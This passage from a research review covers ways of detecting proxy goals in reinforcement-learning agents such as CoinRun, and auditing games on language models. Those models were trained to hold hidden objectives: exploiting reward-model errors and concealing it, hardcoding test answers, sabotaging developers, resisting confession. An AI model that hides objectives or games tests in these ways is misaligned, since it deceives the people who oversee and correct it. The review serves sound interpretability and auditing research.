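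That conclusion may be too strong. The model has only four possible moves, and in an open grid two of them are often equally good, so a slightly wrong map will make many bad moves look right by chance. Overall, the decoded map explained 82.5% of the model's moves, while the real grid explained about 87%. Replacing activations in one layer at a time with activations from a grid where the agent or goal had moved changed the model's choice in none of 456 runs. Replacing them in every layer always changed it. The model may therefore not act on the map that the probe reads from a single layer.

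They also decoded the model's plans. After the model had reasoned, a decoder predicted its next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For the next five moves together, the best result was 7.3%, well above the 0.1% expected from guessing but too low for an investigator to tell where the agent was heading.

The researchers used some of the grids to test something closer to a proxy goal. The model performed perfectly when it needed a key to open a locked door. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

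The map analysis separates errors that fit a mistaken map from all other errors. It does not separate pursuit of a proxy goal of this kind from poor skill, because it always calculates the best route to the intended goal. To look for a proxy, an investigator could also train the probe to recognize keys and calculate a second route, to the key. A bad move that fits only the route to the key would suggest a proxy, and one that fits neither route would suggest poor planning.

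### Success and failure features in a robot

Another approach is to look for features that predict failure directly. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. OpenVLA succeeded in 51.6% of 500 simulated runs across ten household tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the model's activations, then trained a simple classifier to predict the outcome from the features' average activity over 40 steps.

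A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues estimated when recovery became impossible by having the model resume failed runs from saved points, four times from each. Before recovery became impossible, the classifier scored 0.71 at ranking failures above successes, where 0.5 is chance.

| Alarm threshold | Failures caught in time | False alarms in successful runs | Typical warning |
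|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 64% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 55% | 25% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 33% | 14% | 70 steps |

Individual features were easier to interpret. Of the 30 runs in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed. It was usually active when the arm had stalled beside the object it was supposed to move. Feature 1578 was active while the arm carried an object to a basket, and 28 of the 30 runs in which it was most active succeeded. Rogers and colleagues regard such features as markers of the outcome rather than causes of it.

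Feature 480 seems to mark a failure of skill, since the robot goes to the right object but can't move it. The method can't establish this because its labels record only whether the run succeeded, and a robot that skilfully put the wrong object in the basket would also be labelled a failure. Feature 1578 might well be active in such a run, so strong success features in a failed run could be a sign of a wrong goal. Rogers and colleagues did not test this.

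A CoinRun version of the classifier, trained on ordinary levels, would also have few failures to learn from, because the agent that Hilton and colleagues studied rarely failed such levels. None of those failures could show the agent reaching the end without the coin, so the classifier would learn the signs of an imminent death and would probably not flag the agent as it ran past a moved coin.

### Diagnosing one CoinRun episode

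In a level with a coin on a ledge above a saw, an agent might jump, fall short, land on the saw and die. It may have been running right and jumped to clear the saw, or it may have been jumping for the coin. The trajectory and reward are the same in both cases.

An investigator could start with the cause of death. Hilton and colleagues did this for some of their agent's failures. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a saw while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent drifted too far right. Their network has no memory, so the agent could not account for the saw while it was hidden. If the saw feature stops activating just before our agent's jump, that would explain the death but not why the agent was there, since an agent with either goal could make the same mistake.

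The actor's goal is also easier to test because the actor has no memory, so its choice depends only on the current image. The investigator can edit the image from just before the jump and read off the new probability of jumping. These numbers are invented to show how likely a jump would be under each goal.

| Image | Chance of jumping if the goal is to move right | Chance of jumping if the goal is the coin |
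|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Coin erased | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Saw erased | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Both erased | 0.1 | 0.1 |

We can't learn anything here by erasing the coin, because the agent has to jump over the saw whichever goal it has. If we erase the saw instead, an agent that is trying to move to the right no longer has a reason to jump. The edited images should also be fairly similar to the network's training images, since ordinary levels have many ledges with no saw beneath them.

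The investigator can check the answer by restoring the game to the same moment, removing the saw from the level, and playing 100 continuations with the coin visible and 100 with it invisible. If the agent gets the coin 8 times when it is visible and 7 times when it isn't, and otherwise runs on to the end, its goal was to run right. If it gets the coin 40 times when it is visible and 7 times when it isn't, and spends most of the other runs jumping at the ledge, it was pursuing the coin but jumps badly.

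The agent might also ignore the coin because its network doesn't recognize one away from a wall. Langosco and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization if the agent then competently goes somewhere else, even though failing to recognize a coin sounds like a failure of skill. Training with coins in varied places is the remedy both for this agent and for one that recognizes the coin but ignores it.

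An agent can also both pursue a proxy and lack skill. Our agent jumped too short to clear the saw, and if erasing the saw cuts its chance of jumping to 0.1, it was also running to the right rather than going for the coin. Moving the coin in training would not fix its jumping. Practice with saws would improve its jumping, but it would then run past more coins.

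## Detecting in the agent's representations that goal and proxy have come apart

Developers get another chance to catch the proxy when the agent first encounters a coin that has been moved. If an alarm went off when the coin came into view, the agent could stop before running past it, or hand control to someone who knows what it is supposed to do. The alarm would only have to detect that the scene is unlike those in training, not identify the agent's goal. This is called out-of-distribution detection, and a detector can use the image, the agent's activations, or the probabilities that the actor assigns to its possible moves.

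In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that agents should use such detectors to decide when to ask for help. An agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels cannot work out on its own which goal its designers intended. A detector doesn't need a list of possible proxies, so it might work even if nobody had thought of moving the coin.

### How Deep SVDD scores an image

Deep SVDD, short for deep support vector data description, is a detector that several CoinRun studies have used. It learns a mapping φ that turns each input into a short list of numbers, called a code, and packs the codes of the training inputs tightly around a centre c. The input can be an image or a layer's activations. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the procedure:

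1. Train an autoencoder to compress each training input into a code and reconstruct the input from it.
2. Average the codes of the training inputs to get c.
3. Discard the half of the autoencoder that reconstructs. Train the other half, φ, to minimize

(1/n) Σ |φ(xᵢ) − c|² + (λ/2) Σ |W|²

4. Score a new input x by its squared distance from the centre, |φ(x) − c|².

The first sum runs over the n training inputs. The second runs over the network's layers and penalizes large weights W, with λ setting the strength of the penalty.

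The user then chooses a threshold, often a percentile of the training scores. Suppose c = (1, 2). An image with the code (1.1, 1.8) scores 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, and one with the code (1.6, 1.2) scores 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If 99% of training images score below 0.3, a threshold of 0.3 flags only the second image. It also flags 1% of ordinary images, which would cause 0.5 to 5 false alarms on average in a CoinRun level of 50 to 500 steps.

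The simplest way to minimize the distances is to map every input to c, which makes every score zero and the detector useless. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls this "feature map collapse" and describes preventing it as a recurring problem. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that Deep SVDD keeps the training codes close to c but does not spread them evenly around it, so the region that counts as normal can contain large empty spaces. An unfamiliar input whose code falls in one of these spaces gets a normal score.

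A moved coin could go undetected in a similar way. Suppose the code has two numbers, where the first is 1 when a coin is visible and the second is 1 when the end wall is visible. In ordinary levels, both are 1 near the end and 0 elsewhere. If half the training images come from near the end, c is (0.5, 0.5) and every training image scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A coin in the middle of a level has the code (1, 0), which also scores 0.5, so no threshold can separate it from ordinary images, even though this combination never occurred in training.

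Further training of φ could solve this, but nothing in the ordinary levels ensures that it will. If the code depended only on the coin number minus the wall number, every ordinary image would map to the same point, and an image with the coin moved would map to a different one. But a mapping that ignores the coin can also send every ordinary image to the same point, and the distances in the training objective are equally small for both mappings.

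### An agent that could ask an expert

In 2024, Trinh and colleagues tested whether such detectors could help a CoinRun agent. They ran a standard PPO agent on levels where the coin had been moved. At each time step, the agent could either make its own move or ask an expert and make the expert's move instead.

They compared several rules for when the agent should ask for help, using 1,000 random seeds. Five rules measured the agent's uncertainty about its next move, and two used Deep SVDD, trained on the agent's experience of ordinary levels. One of these two took the pixels as input, and the other took the activations of the network's penultimate layer. The agent asked for help when the Deep SVDD score rose above a threshold.

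Asking for help improved the agent's performance, as expected when the helper is an expert. On the harder test, no rule for deciding when to ask did better than asking equally often at random times.

The agent's uncertainty rose mostly at the far wall, after it had missed the coin, which was too late for a useful warning. In training, a level ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so it had never needed to choose a move at a wall with no coin. Letting an expert take over one step at a time may also do little good there, because once the expert's moves had taken the agent back into familiar surroundings, it would probably become confident again and run right.

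An agent that misgeneralizes competently should be confident even when the goal and proxy diverge. If it moves right with probability 0.95 on open ground, and its choice hardly depends on coins, the probability will still be about 0.95 when a coin appears there. Uncertainty becomes less useful for detecting the mistake as the agent adopts the proxy more completely. It is better suited to detecting a failure of skill, such as a jump the agent has not learned to make.

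Trinh and colleagues also trained two reference policies to decide when to ask for help. Both learned from the shifted levels, an advantage no real detector would have. One received the pixels and the other the original agent's activations.

| Input to the reference policy | Asked for help, coin present | Asked for help, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
| Agent's activations | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

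The policy trained on pixels learned to ask when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The policy trained on activations tended to ask near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether to jump and how far. Many of the coins in its training levels were on ledges, so asking there was a good strategy even without detecting coins. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, which explains why the methods based on that state failed.

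### Whether the agent represents the coin

Their conclusion may be right about their agent, but the evidence for it is indirect. Deep SVDD also failed when given the pixels, which contain the coin, so missing information in the activations can't fully explain why the detectors failed.

The reference policy can also miss information that the activations contain. It learned from reward, and asking near ledges may have earned enough that it never learned to use a weak coin signal. It asked at twice the rate when there was no coin, so it was using something that varies with the coin's presence, but that could be the character's location. Erasing the coin from the same images and recomputing the activations would show whether the coin itself made a difference.

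Results from other agents make a total absence of information about the coin less likely. Langosco and colleagues found signs that their agent was slightly drawn to visible coins. If it was, information about the coin must have reached the penultimate layer, because this kind of actor computes its action scores from that layer alone. However, the effect was small and barely appeared in the replication by Shah and colleagues.

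The coin feature that Hilton and colleagues found in layer 2b of another CoinRun network is compatible with Trinh's conclusion if the two networks differ, or if a network loses the coin on the way to its output. There are at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Why it is plausible | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | An early layer detects the coin, and later layers drop it because running right does not require it | Look for the coin in every layer of one network |
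| Architecture | Hilton's team cut the number of convolutional layers, which concentrated the object detectors | Train both designs on the same levels |
| Training | Hilton's agent trained for about 2 billion steps on the original game, with its speed squares | Train one design on both versions and compare checkpoints |

Trinh and colleagues think that PPO more generally fails to capture parts of the world that are not immediately relevant to reward, but they tested only one training method, which isn't enough to support that conclusion. Shah and colleagues' agents were trained without PPO and also ran past coins, but nobody has reported whether those agents represented the coin.

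### A probe at every layer

A more direct test is to train a probe on each layer. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026), which monitors robot models in this way while they run, fits a linear function from a layer's activations z to a chosen quantity. In CoinRun, the probe would compute

w · z + b

and answer "coin" if the result exceeds a cutoff, with the weights w and the constant b learned from labelled images. The experiment could run as follows:

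1. Collect images from levels with the coin in many places, and make a copy of each image with the coin erased.
2. Run the agent's network on all the images and record the activations of every layer.
3. Fit a probe to each layer using some of the levels, and test it on the others.
4. Report the results separately for coins beside the end wall and coins elsewhere.
5. Repeat the test on an untrained network of the same design and on an agent trained with coins in varied places.

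Erasing the coin prevents the probe from succeeding by recognizing ledges or walls, because the two images in each pair are otherwise identical. Probing the untrained network shows how much of the coin's pattern passes through the layers without any learning. Probing the agent trained with varied coins shows how well a probe does when the agent has a reason to keep track of the coin.

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) reports a similar experiment on a maze agent rewarded for finding cheese. The researchers trained a linear probe on each layer to distinguish 2,000 mazes with cheese at one fixed position from 2,000 with no cheese. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of "cheese" answers that are right with the share of cheese mazes that the probe finds.

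| Part of the network | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Outputs of the main convolutional layers and blocks | 99.88–100% |
| Dense layer | 68.36% |
| Action scores | 81.20% |
| Value estimate | 2.73% |

The dense layer's score is poor. With equal numbers of the two kinds of maze, a probe that always predicted "cheese" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 score of 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 67%. The probe did better on the action scores. If the network computes those scores as weighted sums of the dense layer's outputs, as such networks usually do, the best possible probe on the dense layer should be at least as accurate as the best one on the scores. So the dense-layer probe probably missed information that was there.

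The maze result therefore matters for interpreting CoinRun agents. A low score in a late layer does not prove that the network has discarded the object, and the score can fall even in an agent whose reward depends on the object. A late-layer score from a standard CoinRun agent would mean little unless it were compared with the score from an agent trained on varied coins.

With that comparison, the main outcomes would be easier to interpret:

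| Where the probe detects the coin | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| In every layer | The agent represents the coin, and the detectors failed for another reason |
| In early layers only | The network drops the coin, so a detector should use an earlier layer |
| Only beside the end wall | The network represents the coin and wall together, not the coin alone |
| Nowhere | The network never represents the coin in a form that a linear probe can read |

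Nobody appears to have published this experiment on a CoinRun agent that runs past coins.

### Whether later detectors did better

Some of the same researchers went on to build a larger benchmark. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, in 19 environments that included grid worlds, Procgen games and simulated robot tasks. The agent had to pay for help. On each step that the expert controlled, its reward was

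R − αR̄

where R is the ordinary reward, R̄ is roughly the average reward the expert earns per step, and α sets the price of help between 0 and 1. At α = 1, an agent that always handed over would earn about nothing.

The benchmark includes CoinRun, but the shift there is from easy levels to hard ones. An agent that fails the hard levels most likely lacks the skill to complete them, so the results do not show whether a detector would flag a moved coin.

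The method for choosing thresholds is also designed for failures of skill. Since the agent can't practise with the expert before deployment, Danesh and colleagues simulate deployment on training levels. A weakened agent, given half the training in the Procgen games, stands in for the agent that needs help, and the fully trained agent stands in for the expert. If we used this method before moving the coin, both agents would probably run to the right, so the "expert" couldn't teach the weakened agent anything about the coin.

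In the benchmark's first version, no method came top in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random often beat more sophisticated methods. Reference policies given raw observations did better in 15 environments than those given only the agent's hidden activations or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to act alone does not acquire uncertainty information that is helpful and easy to extract. This agrees with the difference between Trinh's two reference policies, though it doesn't show which objects the activations leave out. The final version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), still requires the agent to learn when to ask the expert, with no access to the expert during training.

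Plaut describes a more direct follow-up with Czempin and colleagues (2026) that again used levels with a moved coin. Once the agent asks for help, the expert takes over for the rest of the level. The baseline decides at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Two simple methods did best. MaxProb asks when the probability of the agent's most likely move falls below a threshold, and the other method asks with a fixed probability at every time step. Deep SVDD did not beat the baseline, whether it used images or activations, and neither did an ensemble, a method that typically relies on disagreement among several networks.

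The second method succeeds without detecting the coin. It asks for help mostly in levels where the agent fails, because those levels last longer. Suppose the agent asks with probability 0.005 at each step. If it runs into the coin by accident after 50 steps, the level ends, and the chance that it has asked by then is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or 22%. If it misses the coin and waits at the wall until the 1,000-step limit, the chance is over 99%.

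The change in the rules may also explain why MaxProb improved on random asking this time. An alarm at the far wall is still useful if the expert can take over and go back for the coin, whereas in Trinh's experiment the agent regained control after a single step. If so, MaxProb's better result does not mean it detected the moved coin any earlier.

Plaut calls even the best results only moderately successful and points out that the fixed-probability method works because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If reaching the wall killed the agent, waiting for it to get stuck would be useless. Plaut suggests adding such a penalty to the game. This would test early warning better, because alarms raised after the agent reached the wall would not count.

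Ensembles could fail for a different reason. Networks trained on identical levels could all learn the same proxy. If every network has learned to run right, all of them will choose the same move when the coin appears in the middle of a level, so they could agree on the wrong one.

### Unfamiliar scenes and the wrong goal

No detector can flag a difference that its input doesn't contain. If a layer produces the same activations for an image with a coin and for the same image without it, any score calculated from that layer will be the same for both images.

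The coin must stay in the input, but Deep SVDD's failure on pixels suggests that this may not be enough. Plaut hypothesizes that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those usually studied in this field. If a coin covered 16 of the image's 4,096 pixels, moving it would change at most 32 pixels, less than 1% of the image. A new background could change most of the image without affecting what the agent should do. A threshold on pixel differences low enough to detect the moved coin would also flag every new background.

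*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about detectors built on models trained with labelled data. Uncertainty-based methods classify an input as unfamiliar if the model's prediction is uncertain, and feature-based methods do so if the input's features are far from those of the training data. Both criteria can be wrong, and the resulting errors remain even with a larger model and training set. A further problem in CoinRun is that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would not show which of them place the coin away from the right-hand end.

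This problem also limits theoretical guarantees. Plaut reports a proof that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, and that what it has learned carries over reliably between similar situations. By most simple measures, a level with a moved coin is very similar to an ordinary one, but the right move may be the opposite. The agent would need a measure of similarity that weighted the coin's position heavily, and nothing in ordinary levels would lead it to learn one.

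A developer could instead build an alarm for a specific event, such as a coin appearing with no end wall beside it. Two probes, one for the coin and one for the wall, might be enough if some layer represents both. New backgrounds would not trigger this alarm, and it could go off before the agent reached the coin. But the developer would have to suspect in advance that the coin and the wall might be separated, and anyone who suspected that could also test the agent by moving the coin.

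## Hindsight and blind tests

Most researchers who looked for a proxy inside an agent already knew how the agent behaved when the game changed. Trim and Grayston knew that their mouse went to the corner, and jbkjr and Langosco knew that Hilton's agent ran past moved coins. This makes it hard to judge whether someone who didn't suspect the proxy would have found it with the same methods, though it doesn't make the researchers' explanations wrong.

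### How the answer gets into the analysis

Knowing the proxy can influence an investigator at several points:

| Choice | How knowing the proxy can affect it |
|---|---|
| Layer | The investigator keeps the layer in which the expected feature is clearest |
| Inputs | The investigator picks images in which the goal and the proxy differ, as jbkjr and Langosco did when they chose feature directions using shifted levels |
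| Label | A direction that responds both to coins and to running right at full speed becomes "coin" to one reader and "moving right" to another |
| Stopping point | The investigator stops at the first result that fits and keeps going after one that doesn't |

Suppose an investigator tests each of five layers on four sets of inputs, and each of the 20 combinations has a 5% chance of producing a false match to the known proxy. If the combinations were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Analyses of the same network overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

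An experiment on the network reduces this risk. Kohler and colleagues replaced one quantity in their Pong program, and the failure went away. This shows that their explanation was right, even though they had known where to look, but not that a reader without that knowledge would have found the relevant line of the program.

### Untested stories about saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, counted how often researchers test the conclusions they draw from saliency maps of game-playing agents. They started with 90 papers and found 46 claims in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they proposed an explanation of its behaviour. They gave further experimental evidence for only three of the claims, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps.

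Atrey and colleagues propose rewriting each claim in a form that an experiment could contradict: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to certain behaviour. The experimenter then changes the state of the game and checks whether the saliency map and the behaviour change as predicted. Blurring part of the image, by contrast, produces scenes that the game could never show. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the position of every object.

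They tested three claims, using one agent for each game:

- In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, a popular claim is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks. The map did highlight the tunnel. But when the experimenters shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways, the response weakened in one direction and strengthened in the other, although the tunnel was still there.
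- In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's character. The experimenters altered the display in four ways. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, while the saliency of the score stayed much the same.
- Also in Amidar, enemies seemed to become more salient as they came closer. Measurements showed at most a weak relationship in ordinary play, and almost none when the experimenters moved the enemies themselves.

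The Breakout result doesn't show that the agent ignores tunnels, since it may aim at them only where it usually makes them. The Amidar score is closer to a proxy, because the agent depended on it even though it only records progress. The saliency map correctly marked the score as important but could not show which changes to it would do harm. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but unreliable for confirming them. The Pong map that left out the ball can also be read in two ways, so it needed the same kind of test.

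### Planted cues and unsuspecting users

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled experiment on whether explanations help people find a fault they don't already suspect. Their image classifiers estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. They planted a cue by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

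They checked each model by adding the cue to images that the model had placed in other classes. If more than 85% of these switched to the cue's class, they counted the model as relying on the cue. If fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class, they counted it as clean. They then tested three families of explanation:

- Feature attribution marks the pixels that contributed to an answer. One of the four versions tested was integrated gradients, which Hilton and colleagues had applied to CoinRun.
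- Concept activation measures how much an answer depends on a concept that the user has named.
- Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

For feature attribution, they compared maps using a visual similarity score, where 1 means identical. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods for the hospital tag on hand X-rays.

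| Maps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Cue-reliant model and an ideal map of the tag alone, tag present | 0.65–0.81 |
| Cue-reliant model and clean model, tag absent | 0.35–0.75 |
| Cue-reliant model and clean model, tag present | 0.51–0.68 |
| Clean model and an ideal map of the tag alone, tag present | 0.46–0.61 |

The first row shows that someone who suspected that the model used the tag could confirm it. In the last row, the maps often highlighted the tag even when the model did not use it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

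Adebayo and colleagues take the second row to mean that an unsuspecting user, looking at images without the tag, would get no warning. However, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 in that row, which is weak similarity by the paper's own standard. The two models' maps did differ, but a user with only one model has nothing to compare its maps with.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The answers ran from 1, "definitely not", to 5, "definitely". The researchers warned only some participants about possible cues. The table gives the median answers.

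| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Cue-reliant model, no warning | Cue-reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both the warning and concept activation rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, feature attribution and concept activation lowered the median from 4 to 3, so the explanations may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model.

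An investigator studying an ordinary CoinRun agent is in the same position as the unwarned participants. The end wall is in view whenever the agent reaches the coin, so an attribution map may well highlight the wall, but the map doesn't show that the wall is a substitute for the goal.

### Information that users cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that Adebayo's measures cannot show whether an explanation contains useful information. They demonstrated this by applying the three measures to artificial heatmaps, some ideal and some pure noise. The ideal maps scored 0.99 to 1.00 and the noise scored 0.97 to 1.00.

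Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier, trained to tell from an explanation whether the model behind it relies on a cue. For each cue they trained 100 cue-reliant models and 100 clean ones on simple images of shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and they tested it on the other 30. If the classifier is as good as it can be, its average error in bits is

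1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the explanations of the two kinds of model differ. D is 0 if the explanations are indistinguishable and 1 if they always reveal which kind of model produced them. In practice the classifiers were not good enough for this formula to hold, so the researchers report accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

| Explanation | Small square | Stripe | Noise over the whole image |
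|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Concept extraction | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The explanations therefore contained much information about the cue, often in a form that people could not see. This is compatible with Adebayo's user study, which measured what people could learn from the explanations. But the classifier was trained on models that the researchers had already sorted by their reliance on the cue, and a developer facing an unknown proxy has no such labelled models.

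### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a language model to have a hidden objective and other people try to find out what it is. The best-known example is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The hidden objective was to exploit the systematic errors of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 such errors, for example a preference for answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit the errors and to hide that it was doing so.

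Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The teams used several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, so the result does not show how much the autoencoders contributed. In the replication, on a different language model, researchers found an autoencoder feature that was active where the model exploited the errors. They already knew the objective, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that success in an analysis after unblinding is not strong evidence that investigators could have succeeded while blinded.

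Unlike human players, AI agents can replay a game without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with interpretability tools solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one extra tool. After each investigation, the investigator made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

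With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which did not look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. It had a second AI system write many varied openings for the model to continue. The effect of the interpretability tools depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and how strongly they had trained the model not to confess.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Effect of interpretability tools, on average |
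|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations showing it | Weaker | Little change, at about 34% |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations showing it | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

A tool could also give the investigator a good clue that it failed to use. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. But on models that opposed AI regulation, the autoencoder raised the success rate from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16. Two tools that only prompted the model reached 15 in 16.

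All 56 models in AuditBench had something to find, so it can't be used to measure how often an investigator would flag a clean one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified three models trained to sabotage their developer and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Two harmless models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, since a method that flagged half of all clean models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

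### Predicting behaviour instead of naming a goal

Predictions of what a model will do are easier to score than guesses like "the model flatters people", which a judge has to compare with the planted behaviour. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 language models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. Each rule was a small, randomly drawn decision tree that used one to four of ten listed facts. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's answers and the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's answers to new questions.

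Some models had also learned to explain their rule truthfully, and asking them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. A CoinRun agent can't explain itself, so the models that gave no explanation or a false one are the better comparison. For these models, gradient-based attribution improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and several other methods gave no reliable benefit. According to Zhong and colleagues, the gradient scores reflected which facts drove the decision, while the other methods mostly reflected which facts were in the question. In the same way, a method can show that a CoinRun agent detects the coin without showing whether the agent pursues it.

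Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, applied a similar test to behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, a model misread a short random-number program and gave its range as 2 to 9. The mistake almost disappeared when the experimenters renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI predictor saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder.

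None of the tools helped. Across 1,294 predictions about one model, they changed the predictor's ranking score (where 0.5 is chance) by between −0.012 and +0.004 at every setting tried. The tools' outputs usually included both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever a claim that one caused the other. The experiment excluded tools that alter activations, because altering them comes close to running the edit itself. The result is therefore not evidence against ablation or erasing the coin from an image.

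Karvonen and colleagues also checked whether discoveries credited to an interpretability tool had needed the tool. For four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, they described only the behaviour to two older language models. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. On CoinRun, too, one could guess "move right" from a description of the training levels alone.

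### Whether planted goals resemble learned ones

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that tools did better in auditing games because a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word that is active when nobody has mentioned it. An investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of an unplanted behaviour is usually something in the conversation itself. CoinRun is more like an unplanted behaviour, because coins and walls both belong in the level and neither would look out of place.

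The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks were still much easier to find in some models than in others, and no training method consistently made them easiest to find.

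Quirks tended to be harder to find when researchers mixed them into a model's original training instead of adding them afterwards, or trained a fresh model on the answers of a model that already had the quirk. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led an investigator to the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the models trained on their answers. If goals that arise in ordinary training are more like these harder cases, most auditing results are too optimistic.

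Szablewski and colleagues got their best results by comparing a model with its version from before it had the quirk. A CoinRun agent has no earlier version without the proxy, because its network starts from random weights.

The error can also go the other way, because planting a behaviour can damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that their general conversation had become worse and their written reasoning less natural. They retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method. One tool, the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, improved most at finding the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Some of the failures in *Pando* may therefore be due to damaged models rather than the tools.

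### A blind test for proxy goals

Small agents allow a test in which nobody plants the goal and the answer is still known. It needs agents that trained in the same way and score alike on training levels, but that learned different goals because of their random seeds. It could run as follows, with coin-seekers and right-runners as the example:

1. A training team trains many agents, changing only the seed, and keeps those whose scores on ordinary levels fall within a narrow range.
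2. The team tests them on shifted levels, sorts them by a rule fixed in advance, and keeps the results secret.
3. The team fills each of 20 places by tossing a coin to decide which kind of agent to draw.
4. The investigators receive the 20 networks and the training levels, and have a fixed amount of time. For each agent they write down what goal they think it pursues and which part of the network led them to think so.
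5. The training team then names the two candidate goals, and the investigators write down a probability for each agent that it seeks the coin.
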